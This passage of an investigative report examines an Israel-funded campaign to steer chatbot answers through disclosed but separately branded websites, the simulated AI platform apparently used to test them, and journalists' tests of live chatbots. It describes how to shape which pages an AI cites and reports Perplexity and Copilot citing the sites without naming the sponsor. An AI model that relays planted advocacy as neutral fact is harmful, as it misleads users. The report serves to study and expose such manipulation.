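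The Israel-Palestine pair averaged 4.85, one of the most uneven results among the 16 pairs of countries in conflict or tension, but the result did not reliably favour either side. Of 259 comparisons, 102 favoured Israel, 75 favoured Palestine and 82 favoured neither, and the overall result reversed when the researchers asked Claude in a different way which side came off better. In the comparisons with Iran, 171 favoured Israel and 22 favoured Iran. Some of that lean may have come from Claude's scoring, because it shrank when the researchers hid the countries' names.

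The researchers also reworded only the opening line of some prompts to see how much the scores varied when the countries stayed the same. The answers still differed by 2.54 points on average, compared with 3.78 when they swapped the countries. About two thirds of the apparent bias in that sample was therefore ordinary variation between answers. Without this control, researchers could easily mistake the whole 3.78-point difference for prejudice.

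This is evidence that the models themselves are not uniformly hostile to Israel. But the test used invented events and no web search, so it doesn't refute Parscale's complaint, which was about the information that AI platforms draw on. Also, none of the seven models is a live chatbot of the kind most Americans use.

Chatbots' answers may also depend on the language of the question. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT, Claude and Gemini to judge 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, and each model's assessments varied with the language. The evidence on Israel is thinner. Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (2026) reports that, in a test of 800 responses, four platforms were worse at rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. Parscale's campaign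 is aimed at Americans, so English answers matter most for judging his premise, but they may not represent what chatbots tell the rest of the world.

### Critical sources and wrong answers

A source can be critical of Israel and still be accurate. Haaretz regularly criticizes the Israeli government and can still report events correctly, and a government-controlled outlet can give the right number of hostages remaining in Gaza. An article friendly to Israel may get its facts wrong, or it may mislead by leaving out what the other side did, even if every sentence is true.

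Ratings of news outlets measure political lean and reliability separately. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that GPT models with web search tended to cite left-leaning sources with high reliability ratings. Those citations would look like a problem to someone who considered lean but ignored reliability. The phrase "anti-Israel information" doesn't distinguish a source's lean from its reliability.

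The Free Beacon complains that ChatGPT's answers on genocide give Israel's side only as brief denials near the end. That is a reasonable complaint about balance, and researchers could test it by comparing how fully the answers explain each side's arguments. But it doesn't show that anything in the answers is false. Anyone can check factual claims in the answers, such as ChatGPT's statement that no court had conclusively ruled on the genocide question, against court records.

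To show that chatbots are wrong about Israel, researchers would have to check a large sample of answers claim by claim, including the claims that favour Israel. Suzgun and colleagues checked chatbots' answers about general news against published facts, and the best models got more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average when the models had to answer in their own words. It also fell sharply when a question contained a false premise, which is a particular risk with Gaza because people often include their own version of events in their questions.

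## How a simulated AI platform works and what it can predict

To predict which pages a live chatbot will use, a simulated AI platform must select pages in a similar way. Axios doesn't explain how Parscale's team built its platform. But most systems of this kind use the same few parts, and Market Brew's manuals and patents describe software with nearly all of them.

### Building a simulator

The builder first collects web pages with a crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links. For questions about Gaza, the collection might include the campaign websites, news reports, encyclopedia articles and United Nations documents.

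Software then cuts each page into passages, because a chatbot usually needs only a few relevant paragraphs. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the user's question. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions, even if the texts share few words. For example, the vector for "civilian deaths in Gaza" would be close to the one for "Palestinians killed in the war."

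The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question vector *q* and a passage vector *p*, it equals (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|). The software multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a result near 0 means that the texts are unrelated. The measure reflects subject matter and doesn't test whether a passage is true.

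Real systems also use other factors, such as how trustworthy a website seems. A simulator can imitate this by giving each page several scores, multiplying each score by a weight, and ranking the pages by the total. The builder doesn't know the real system's weights, so software estimates them through calibration: it tries one set, compares the resulting ranking with the real system's, and adjusts the weights until the two rankings are similar.

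As a last, optional step, the simulator passes the top passages to a language model, which writes an answer.

### Market Brew's software

Market Brew first modelled ordinary search engines. In *Navigable website analysis engine*, Stouffer, Stouffer and Fink (2013) patented a program that crawls a website, scores its pages and links much as a search engine might, and shows the owner what went into each score. They applied in 2008, long before ChatGPT. The patent's claims cover scores that don't depend on any particular search phrase, so the scores estimate a page's general importance rather than how well it answers a question. Market Brew's *The patent behind the matrix in search* acknowledges that the system didn't exactly reproduce a live search engine and ignored user behaviour, such as how long people stay on a page.

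According to Market Brew's very promotional *The history of search has been rewritten*, the company added calibration later, in 2013, when Google began to weight its ranking factors differently from one search to the next. Market Brew adopted a method called particle swarm optimization, which starts with many different sets of weights. In each round, every set moves partly towards its own best result so far and partly towards the best result of the whole group.

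Market Brew added cosine similarity to its model in January 2024 and began modelling AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, that May, according to its *RELEASE NOTES from 2024 and beyond* (2024). Its *Release Notes* (2025) describe a tool that expands one prompt into several related ones, as Google's AI Mode does, and scores a page's passages against each.

Market Brew therefore had most of the parts for the fake platform before Israel hired Parscale. Its *Customer Manual* (2025), dated five weeks after the parties signed the contract, describes two tools that could have served as the platform or as a starting point for it.

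One is Ask, which the manual calls an "AI-mode search engine sandbox." The user types a question, and Ask searches the client's own pages and returns the ten passages that match it best, each with a similarity score. A score above 0.85 counts as a strong match, and one below 0.6 suggests that the website doesn't cover the subject. If the team used Ask in this form, every result would have come from a campaign website, so the test could show which campaign article matched a question best, but not whether a chatbot would choose that article over one from Reuters.

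The other tool, the Ranking Blueprint, would make a fairer test because the client's page competes with other websites. It is a calibrated model of the results for a single search phrase. Users can run a search inside it, change a page, and check whether the page moves up. They can also test a page before publishing it, which a live chatbot doesn't allow. A later edition of Market Brew's *Customer Manual* lists the tool as Ranking Sensor, its new name, with an option called "Simulate a ChatGPT Search." That option sounds a lot like what Axios described, but it isn't in the matching passage of the October 2025 edition, so Market Brew may have added it after the tests.

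Market Brew's *How It Works* advertises models that clients can calibrate to any search engine, "from Google to LLM platforms" (large language models). The manuals describe calibrating them against search rankings from an outside data supplier or against a list of web addresses the user enters. A user could presumably enter pages that ChatGPT had cited, but there is no evidence that Parscale's team did.

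Very little of this is certain for the project itself:

| Step | Market Brew's product | Parscale's project |
|---|---|---|
| Collect pages | Crawls the client's website and its rivals | Campaign websites included; other pages unknown |
| Split pages into passages | 700 characters each | Inferred |
| Turn passages into vectors | 1,536 numbers each | Inferred |
| Score and rank | About 40 weighted factors | Platform selected content; method inferred |
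| Adjust the weights | Particle swarm optimization, one search phrase per model | Inferred |
| Write an answer | Included in later versions of Ask | Unknown |

### How the weights decide the winner

An invented example shows how much a simulator's results depend on calibration. Page A is a long report from an established news organization, and page B is a new campaign article worded much like the user's question. The simulator scores both pages from 0 to 1 on similarity to the question, source quality and structure. The last two columns list the weights in that order.

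| Page | Similarity | Source quality | Structure | Total with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Total with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

With the first set of weights, page A's total is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.80, and it beats page B. With the second set, which gives less weight to source quality, page B wins by 0.85 to 0.78. If the live chatbot behaves like the first set and the simulator uses the second, the team will see its article (page B) win every time, while the chatbot's users get the news report (page A).

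### Where the imitation breaks down

*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how chatbots choose pages. For 90 days, the researchers put commercial questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity through their developer interfaces, and collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. Most questions were about home internet service in the United States, and the rest were about a niche type of business software. The researchers later reran the home internet questions and recorded ChatGPT's search queries and the ranked list of pages each search returned.

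In the repeat runs, ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved, so a simulator of retrieval at least models the right step. The study used small, cheap models and included no political questions, so the exact figures could be quite different for Gaza. But the obstacles it found would affect any simulator.

The search queries a chatbot writes are hard to predict. ChatGPT typically split a question into about four short queries that kept 43 per cent of the original words. When researchers asked it the same question twice in one day, the two sets of queries overlapped by 2.7 per cent and the cited pages by 15 per cent. Market Brew's tool for expanding prompts is designed to predict these queries, even though ChatGPT rarely repeats them.

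Live systems also evaluate pages using criteria that outsiders can't see. Similarity in meaning had a correlation of only 0.20 with ChatGPT's ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and Chen and Koudas attribute much of the order to signals they couldn't observe. These may include filters that remove pages from little-known websites. They could measure the influence of the model's memory. At the same rank, a website that the model named without searching had 1.6 times the odds of a citation. The campaign websites couldn't be in the memory of a model trained before they existed, so a simulator that ignored this effect would probably overrate them.

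The choice of search provider also affects what a simulator can predict. Market Brew built its models mainly around Google, but 97 per cent of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, and 99 per cent were missing from Bing's top 30. About half of the retrieved pages came from websites that appeared in Google's top 50. A simulator that matched Google perfectly might therefore predict some of the right websites but almost none of the right pages.

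Even a good match weakens over time. The researchers looked at why ChatGPT cited some pages of a website more than others, and measured how much of that pattern carried over from one two-week period to another. Periods two weeks apart shared 40 per cent of the variation, while those ten weeks apart shared only 14 per cent. By comparison, Market Brew warns users that a model is out of date after 90 days. According to the later manual, some models will never calibrate well, partly because the ranking data and the downloaded pages can be two to three months apart.

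Developers can also change how often a chatbot searches. MediaPost's *Search fills the gaps for AI chat* cites a report by Semrush, a marketing software company, in which the share of ChatGPT sessions with search enabled ranged from 15 to 66.3 per cent over the study period. Predictions about retrieval don't apply when ChatGPT answers without searching.

### Fitting to past results

A simulator can reproduce old results perfectly and still fail on new ones. Suppose the builder in the invented example knows only that the live chatbot ranked page A above page B. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 reproduce that order. Weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 do too, scoring A at 0.83 and B at 0.60, so the builder can't use the ranking to choose between them.

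Now the team writes page C, which scores 0.90 for similarity, 0.8 for source quality and 0.5 for structure. The first set of weights predicts that C will beat A by 0.83 to 0.80, while the other predicts that C will lose by 0.80 to 0.83. Both simulators fit the past equally well but give opposite predictions for the one page the team cares about.

Market Brew's models are especially prone to this problem. Each model weights about 40 factors to match a single list of search results, so many different settings could produce nearly the same order. The software also has some choice over which websites to include, and it can replace those whose rankings have shifted or whose pages it can't download properly. This makes a close fit easier to achieve and less impressive.

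Market Brew scores each model on how closely its results match the real ones, and considers anything above roughly 1,000 good. The score measures agreement with the results the software used for calibration, so a high score doesn't show that the model can predict anything else. Market Brew warns customers that a single model is "evidence, not truth" and tells them to look for patterns across several.

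### Checking a simulator against live chatbots

The proper check is to predict citations for questions that played no part in building the simulator, and then compare the predictions with the citations live chatbots give. The builder would fix the weights in advance and record every prediction. Someone who hadn't read the campaign websites would write the questions, to avoid repeating the websites' wording. Testers would then ask each chatbot every question many times.

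The comparison needs care because campaign pages may rarely appear. Suppose a simulator predicts a campaign citation for 60 of 200 questions, and the live chatbot produces one for only three, including two the simulator picked. The simulator has found two of the three real citations, but 58 of its 60 predictions were wrong. A rule that always predicted "no citation" would be right for 197 of the 200 questions. The testers should report how many predicted citations appeared and how many real ones the simulator missed, and compare both figures with those from a simpler method, such as ranking pages by similarity alone.

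Marketers know how to build a basic simulated AI platform. *The AI Search Manual*, by the marketing agency iPullRank, describes a small simulator that retrieves passages for a question and reports how much they overlap with the citations in Google's live AI results.

Chen and Koudas's repeat runs indicate how well a simulator could do. They used the same ChatGPT model with its actual search tool, which is about as close to the original as an outsider can get. The pages retrieved in those runs explained 32 per cent of the variation in how often ChatGPT had cited different pages of the same website. The figure was 42 per cent for the final days before the repeat runs, but only 14 per cent for the first two weeks of the study. A homemade imitation of ChatGPT's search would be unlikely to do better.

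### Research on which pages chatbots cite

Published research supports parts of the team's finding that AI platforms favour solid sources, a factual tone and tight organization, but the effects look small.

Academic study of generative engine optimization began in 2023 with a paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues that named the field. According to Chen and Koudas, the paper defined the task as rewriting a page to make it more visible in a model's answer, with the model given a fixed set of sources. That design isolates the effect of the writing, but it guarantees that the page is among the sources the model receives. A simulated platform with a small collection of pages has much the same weakness.

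A later paper, *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (September 2025), scored pages on 16 groups of measurable features. It calls structured page features "a key determinant" of whether an AI engine cites a document, which fits the team's point about organization.

Chen and Koudas's results show how a finding like that can arise even if the features do nothing. They compared pages in two ways, first across all websites and then only with other pages of the same website:

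| Feature | Difference in citations across websites | Difference within a website |
|---|---|---|
| Block of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Machine-readable labels (schema.org) | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the differences between pages on the same website was statistically significant. Question blocks appeared on 43 per cent of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and on 23 per cent in the least-cited quarter. Successful websites use these features more often, so someone comparing pages from different websites would wrongly attribute the websites' success to the features. The team could have made the same mistake if its simulated platform picked well-organized pages from prominent publishers.

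The evidence on organization is mixed, even among pages from the same website. Headings, lists and tables made no reliable difference to how often the chatbots cited a page overall. But among pages that ChatGPT had already retrieved and ranked equally, it was more likely to cite shorter pages and those with more headings. Being short and well organized may therefore help a page a little once a chatbot has retrieved it.

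Sourcing is harder to assess. The closest feature in the study is the number of links to other websites, which doesn't measure the quality of the sources. It had no clear effect. Similarly, Market Brew's list of factors includes the average link authority of the pages an article links to, which would reward a link to a prominent website whether or not that website supported the article's claim.

Neither the study nor Market Brew's list includes a measure of factual tone. If the team tested for tone, it must have used something else, perhaps a language model that read the passages.

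The best-supported trait is a close match between a page and the questions people ask. Within the same website, pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to the questions got 15.5 per cent more citations. Axios doesn't include this trait in the team's finding.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) finds that rewriting a page can repair only some of the causes of its failure to get citations. Chen and Koudas's figures suggest this is because page features matter much less than retrieval. All the features they measured, including how closely a page matched the questions, together explained 2.8 per cent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website, while retrieval explained 32 per cent. Even if the team's three traits are real, they may be of little help in predicting whether ChatGPT will cite a given article.

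## How the findings shaped the websites

Clock Tower X has filed hundreds of pages from the campaign websites under FARA, so anyone can read them. Many of the articles have, at least on the surface, the traits that AI platforms favoured in the team's tests: solid sources, a factual tone and tight organization. The tests may not be why the articles were written this way.

### The websites and how many there are

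Clock Tower X's websites look like the work of separate organizations. The company presents Factsignal as a fact-checking service whose mission, as Poulson quotes it, is "to restore clarity through credible sourcing and verifiable facts." Cognitura is a "research and education platform" on how radical groups recruit members. Paxpoint is about peace, Justorium about law, and Culturavia about the cultural and religious ties between Israel and the United States.

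Published counts of the websites differ. The Washington Examiner named 11 in March 2026, and Axios counted nine in April. The Russian state broadcaster RT en Español reported "at least ten" in July in *Israel gasta millones en una campaña para moldear respuestas de la IA* (2026), probably drawing on an investigation Drop Site News had published the day before. The Israeli investigative outlet Shomrim refers to roughly a dozen in *Netanyahu Wants to End U.S. Military Aid*.

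The websites' footers explain most of the disagreement over how many there are. Factsignal's article *A Palestinian Pattern of Backing the Wrong Side* (26 March 2026) ends with links to eight sister websites under the heading "Friends for Peace." Including Factsignal makes nine, which is probably where Axios got its number. The Washington Examiner lists the same nine plus Feeding You Fiction and Truth About Iran. Poulson also found nine brands in early 2026, but not the same nine.

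| Website | Subject | Poulson | Washington Examiner | Factsignal's footer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factsignal | Fact-checking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paxpoint | Israel's pursuit of peace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allyvia | Benefits of the alliance for Americans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Culturavia | Cultural and religious ties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Econora | Trade | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Innovascope | Israeli technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
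| Justorium | Law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CompassionPulse | Human cost of war, relief work | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cognitura | Radicalization | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feeding You Fiction | Rebuttals of Israel's critics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Truth About Iran | Criticism of Iran | No | Yes | No |
| Allies for Peace | Pro-Israel videos and emails | Yes | No | No |

The three lists together contain 12 names, which fits Shomrim's "roughly a dozen." The figure of ten could be the nine names in the footer plus one of the others.

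Axios didn't count all of the team's websites that were online. In an email that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in May, the firm promoted Truth About Iran from an Allyvia address on 22 April, three days before the Axios story. Axios may have counted only the websites that the team built with AI platforms in mind. That would explain why it left out Feeding You Fiction, which Poulson describes as relying on videos rather than documentation.

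Every website carries the notice that FARA requires. The filed pages from December 2025 and February 2026 have it only at the bottom. From late March, the filed articles also have it at the top, so readers can see who paid for them without scrolling down.

### Factsignal's article on "Globalize the Intifada"

Clock Tower X filed Factsignal's *Globalize the Intifada* (2026) on 5 June, six weeks after Axios described the tests. If the team was applying what it had learned, the article should reflect that. It is about a slogan common at pro-Palestinian demonstrations. "Intifada" is Arabic for "uprising," and most people associate it with the two Palestinian uprisings against Israel that began in 1987 and 2000.

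The article is well organized, with a short introduction, a table of contents and six "key takeaways" at the top, followed by brief sections under plain headings. One heading, "What Does 'Intifada' Mean?", is a question people might well type into a chatbot. Most of the takeaways make sense on their own, so a chatbot that retrieved only one would still have a complete statement to use.

The article's sourcing is weaker than it looks. Its four footnotes lead to the Centre for Israel and Jewish Affairs (a Canadian advocacy group), the American Jewish Committee (twice), and the Combat Antisemitism Movement. All three groups campaign against antisemitism and support Israel. They are good sources for how the slogan sounds to many Jews, and for the article's claim that Jewish organizations have condemned it, but poor sources for what the people chanting it mean. The article gives those people's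 explanation only briefly, without footnotes, and argues against it.

Factsignal puts the Israeli death toll of the Second Intifada at more than 1,000, which is in line with common estimates. This is the easiest number in the article to check, but it has no footnote either, though a link to a casualty database would have been easy to add. Factsignal gives no figure for Palestinian deaths, although far more Palestinians than Israelis died, so its account of the uprising is incomplete even if every number is correct.

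The article's tone is only partly factual. It includes dates, definitions and phrases like "critics argue," but the headline calls the slogan "genocidal" before the article offers any evidence. A stand-in that scored passages separately might miss this, since the section defining the word is fairly neutral.

### How other pages compare

Paxpoint's *Hezbollah Disarmament Is Key To Ending the Conflict* (May 2026) has the same layout, with six footnotes. Two cite the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli think tank, and one cites the Israeli military. The others cite the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, the media-monitoring group CAMERA and AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby in Washington. None cites a Lebanese source or a news agency.

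Paxpoint cites AIPAC for the statement that United Nations resolutions require militias in Lebanon to disarm. The statement is correct, but the footnote sends readers to the lobby's page about one of the resolutions instead of to the resolutions themselves, which are short public documents. Though its name doesn't show it, the Washington Institute began as an AIPAC spinoff meant to produce more academic and independent research, according to the Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front*.

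According to the same report, which is critical of Israel's influence campaigns, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) gave its mission as education "to enhance Israel's image in North America" when it applied for tax-exempt status in 2001. FDD is the think tank that counted chatbots' citations of Al Jazeera. A Cognitura article that Clock Tower X filed with Factsignal's page on the intifada mostly summarizes an FDD report on Qatari money in the United States. The article names FDD throughout but doesn't mention FDD's history. A reader would want to know about FDD's origins before treating it as a neutral authority, though those origins don't make its figures wrong.

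Some of the articles cite stronger sources, but not always for the claims that need them. A Factsignal article in the same filing as the Paxpoint page accuses Hezbollah of hiding weapons in ambulances. It cites Reuters, the Associated Press and Axios, but for the uncontroversial point that a ceasefire had been extended after talks in Washington. For the accusation, it cites the Israeli military and an Israeli news site. The introduction refers to "reported use" of ambulances, but the first takeaway, the sentence a chatbot is most likely to pick up, states the accusation as fact.

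Another Factsignal article, which Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June, says that a growing number of progressives are reconsidering anti-Zionism. Most of its footnotes cite opinion articles in outlets such as The Atlantic, the Jerusalem Post and Spiked. Those articles show that some writers hold this view, but surveys taken at different times would be needed to show whether their number is growing.

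Allyvia's *A Strategic Power Move* (February 2026) reports that the United States is going ahead with a nuclear power plant on Israeli soil, under American sovereignty, to supply data centers. The article explains the project's legal basis and strategic purpose in a calm, confident voice, with a table of contents and five takeaways. It cites no sources, and nothing else on the page would help a reader find out whether the plant exists.

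Many articles also contain links that look like references but lead to the campaign's own pages. The introduction to the Paxpoint article on Hezbollah has three. In an FAQ, Cognitura supports its account of Qatar's influence by linking to "Cognitura's review of Qatar's influence campaign." Software that counted links without checking where they led could rate these articles as thoroughly sourced.

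### What the tests could have changed

The filings can be used to trace the form of the articles over time. The FARA index shows that Clock Tower X submitted material every second day for most of July 2026. But some articles reached the Justice Department a month after publication, so the date on the page is more reliable for dating them than the filing date.

| Article | Date | Key takeaways | Table of contents | Sources |
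|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassionPulse on aid convoys | December 2025 | Yes | No | None |
| Allyvia on a nuclear plant | February 2026 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Culturavia on American values | February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Links in the text |
| Factsignal on Palestinian alliances | March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Four footnotes |
| Paxpoint on Hezbollah | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Six footnotes |
| Factsignal on the intifada | June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Four footnotes |

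The earliest of these, *Aid Convoys and Civilian Protection* (2025), refers to reports from aid workers and praise from "many American observers" without naming any of them. By late March, numbered footnotes appeared regularly. This change would make sense if the team had learned from its tests that AI platforms favour sourced articles.

This is weak evidence, though, because the table compares different websites, whose writers and editors may have had different habits from the start. Paxpoint allows a slightly better comparison. An article about Fatah, the Palestinian party, that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in late January seems to end without footnotes, as does one about disarming Hamas that Clock Tower X (2026) filed two weeks earlier. A Paxpoint article from 26 March has six footnotes, including links to the New York Times, CNN and PBS.

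Paxpoint's writing changed between January and March, but the test results may not have been the reason. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, gave the writers many news reports to cite. A new editor could have asked for footnotes, or Market Brew could have recommended them as part of its standard advice. Axios doesn't say when the tests took place, and no public record shows the same page before and after testing.

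The takeaways are even harder to credit to the tests, because they were already there in December and because summaries, tables of contents and question sections are common on commercial websites designed to rank well on Google. Cognitura's question section may not help with chatbots, since pages with such a section got no more citations than other pages of the same website in Chen and Koudas's study of AI citations.

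The tests may also have influenced other details, such as the length of sections or the wording of headings. In July, Factsignal (2026) published an article called "Historical Context of Gaza Before 2005" that opens with the question of whether Israel intends to control Gaza permanently. The question has little to do with the headline but resembles one a person might ask ChatGPT. Other contractors use the same technique. Porath found that nearly all the headlines on the Hanover Institute's website were questions of this kind.

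The decision to build the websites came before any test the team could have run on them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre collected press reports from September 2025 that already described the aim of influencing ChatGPT, and the contract had named Market Brew's software. Which side the articles would take depended on the client, the Israeli government, rather than on the tests. The law requires the notice about the sponsor, and many of the topics follow the news, such as the war in Iran.

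If the team did learn that a factual tone works best, not everyone applied the lesson. Clock Tower X's *Israel Had No Choice* (2026), a Justorium article from June, has a table of contents but reads like a newspaper editorial, starting with its headline. It may have been written for human readers, whom the campaign also reaches through emails and advertising. Carelessness is another possibility. In January, Paxpoint's contact details included a website template's sample email address and the phone number 123-456-7890, which was still in the page's links in May. In December, a CompassionPulse article about families living under rocket fire had a summary about past court decisions and international law, apparently left over from another page.

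### The dispute over the content

Parscale told the Washington Examiner that the work on the websites is fully disclosed, and he denied that it is a "foreign influence campaign." He said its purpose was to correct "demonstrably false claims by Iran" that careless news outlets had spread. When the newspaper suggested that it was ironic for websites funded by Israel to attack foreign influence, he replied that there was nothing ironic about pointing out foreign disinformation while working to correct it.

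He is largely right about disclosure, since the notices are on the pages and the filings are public. By contrast, the Hanover Institute originally claimed on its website that it had no outside funding, according to Porath.

Even with the notices, critics object to how the websites look. The Washington Examiner calls them "front websites" because each has its own name, logo and supposed purpose. These separate identities could matter more for a chatbot than for a person. If a chatbot retrieved the same claim from Factsignal, Cognitura and Justorium, it might treat one government's position as agreement among three organizations. It might also leave out the notice, as Perplexity and Copilot did when Drop Site News asked them about Paxpoint.

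Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at the advocacy group Public Citizen, objects to the method. He told the Washington Examiner that he had never heard of a foreign or domestic lobby manipulating search results before. Businesses have tried to improve their search rankings for decades, so his objection is stronger against governments and lobbyists using the technique than against the technique itself.

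The argument that the websites correct falsehoods is harder to accept for the sites as a whole, because only some articles respond to specific claims. Others, like Allyvia's on the nuclear plant or Culturavia's on Israel's new ambassador to the Christian world, don't correct anything in particular. Parscale also defended the published facts as "fully aligned with longstanding U.S. policy," but agreement with U.S. policy doesn't show that they are true.

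Much of the websites' war coverage is interpretation, which nobody can check the way they can check a date. Shaw (2026), in *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran*, describes articles that appeared within days of the first American and Israeli strikes. One presented the bombing of Iran's Interior Ministry as an advance for human rights. Another argued that Iran had begun the conflict in 1979 and that the killing of its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was bound to follow. The websites also published the claim that Iranians had "celebrated" the strikes. Some may well have done so, but the claim implies that Iranians in general did.

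The most serious criticism, from the Quincy Institute, concerns the articles on the killing of Hind Rajab and on Gaza's journalists. The second of these, "The Reality Behind Gaza's 'Journalists'," claims that most of them had ties to terrorist groups. Supporting that claim would require a list of the territory's journalists, a definition of a link, and evidence about each person. A few documented cases would not establish a majority, however reliable the sources.

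A simulated AI platform would not catch a factual error like a wrong death toll. If someone changed the Israeli death toll in Factsignal's article on the intifada from 1,000 to 10,000, the passage would keep the same subject, tone, heading and links. Software that scores similarity, structure and links would rate the false version almost the same as the true one. An accurate eyewitness account in angry, disorganized prose could score worse than either.

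A footnote doesn't solve the problem, because the software would also have to open the source, find the relevant passage, and judge whether the passage supports the claim and whether the source is reliable. A person could do this before an article goes online, but Axios reports no such step in the team's work.

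## What outsiders found when they questioned real chatbots

Between March and August 2026, journalists questioned chatbots to see whether they cited websites that Israel had paid for. Two early tests of Parscale's websites produced no citations, but one in July produced some. In August, chatbots cited the Hanover Institute, a website that another contractor runs for Israel, in some tests but not in others. The tests show that chatbots can cite such websites, but they were too small to show how often this happens.

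### The first two tests

The Washington Examiner ran the first outside test in March. It prompted ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but couldn't get any of them to cite the 11 websites it had identified. It was apparently trying to produce a citation, so its failure is slightly more informative than a miss on a randomly chosen question. But it didn't publish the prompts, so nobody can repeat the test. It also didn't publish the number of attempts, and failure on twenty varied prompts would be much stronger evidence than failure on two.

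It also isn't clear whether the chatbots searched the web each time, and without a search they could hardly have cited websites so new.

Axios reported one ChatGPT search in April. The question, about Israel and Hamas, used language from one of the websites, but ChatGPT cited none of them. Using the website's language should have made a citation more likely, though perhaps only slightly, because ChatGPT rewrites a question into its own search queries. Israel and Hamas was also one of the hardest subjects for a small website to be cited on.

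Neither test refutes the claim by Parscale's team that popular AI systems were using information from the websites. The journalists looked for citations, but a chatbot can use a page without citing it. A handful of questions to three chatbots could also easily miss something that happens once in fifty answers.

### Perplexity's one-word answer

The first published examples of chatbots citing Parscale's websites appeared on 28 July in the Quincy Institute's report for Drop Site News. Drop Site had asked Perplexity, an AI search engine that lists its sources beside each answer, "Is it beneficial for the US to enhance military cooperation with Israel?" Perplexity answered only "Yes." The first source it listed was Allyvia, the campaign website about how the alliance benefits Americans. Microsoft's Copilot also cited Parscale's websites.

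This is the published result closest to what Israel ordered in the 2025 contract. Perplexity gave the answer the client would want and listed the client's website first among its sources. YAC News adds that the answer did not indicate that a foreign government had paid for the website.

It is harder to tell whether Allyvia caused Perplexity's "Yes." American governments of both parties have supported military cooperation with Israel for decades, so Perplexity could have found many other pages that favour it. Settling this would require asking the question again without Allyvia among the sources.

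The wording also suited Allyvia very well. The title of one of its articles, "The Economic and Security Benefits of U.S. Support for Israel," nearly restates the question. Someone worried about the alliance would be more likely to ask whether it draws the United States into wars, and Perplexity might then have retrieved quite different pages.

The Quincy Institute also concluded that tens of millions of Americans were increasingly likely to get answers that Parscale had manipulated. The citations alone can't support a claim about that many people. The claim depends partly on Drop Site's separate count of the campaign's pages in Common Crawl, an archive of possible training data, and finding pages there doesn't show that chatbots' answers changed.

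YAC News's summary, published in October, is also easy to misread. It lists Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT as chatbots that have cited "the material," which includes the work of both contractors. ChatGPT cited the Hanover Institute. In the tests of Parscale's websites, only Perplexity and Copilot cited them.

### Whether chatbots name the sponsor

Drop Site also asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, the campaign's website about Israel's pursuit of peace. According to the Quincy Institute, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini flagged that the website was part of an Israeli influence operation, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. Those are the same two chatbots that cited the campaign's websites in Drop Site's other test.

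Drop Site's result is only partly reassuring even for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, because the question named the website. A chatbot asked to describe Paxpoint will probably look it up, and it can find the website's legal notice or news reports about Parscale. A chatbot asked about disarming Hezbollah might use a Paxpoint article without looking into the publisher. The test doesn't show how the three chatbots would answer that kind of question.

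A larger audit on a different subject suggests that such warnings are rare in ordinary answers. In September, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, published an audit of 168 answers from seven chatbots to questions about the American midterm elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of the answers (48.2 per cent) cited at least one partisan website that imitated a local newspaper. Only one answer identified a cited website as partisan.

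NewsGuard sells labels that tell users how reliable a source is, so it benefits from showing that chatbots don't provide this information. The comparison is also inexact because Parscale's websites carry a notice naming Israel, which a chatbot can read, while a partisan website may not name its sponsor so plainly. But 80 missing warnings out of 81 is a much worse record than two out of five, and the difference may well come from asking about a subject instead of a named website.

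### How the AI companies responded

Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude shows users low-quality sources and tries to make such cases less likely. The newspaper doesn't report whether Anthropic considers Parscale's websites low-quality. Google declined to comment, and OpenAI didn't respond.

Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Portuguese version of the Drop Site investigation, includes a reply from Perplexity representative Beejoli Shah, who said Perplexity was built to give people answers with citations and links to several sources, so they can read the originals and reach their own conclusions.

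Anyone who opened Perplexity's link to Allyvia could learn who paid for the website, but someone who gets a one-word answer to a yes-or-no question has little reason to open it.

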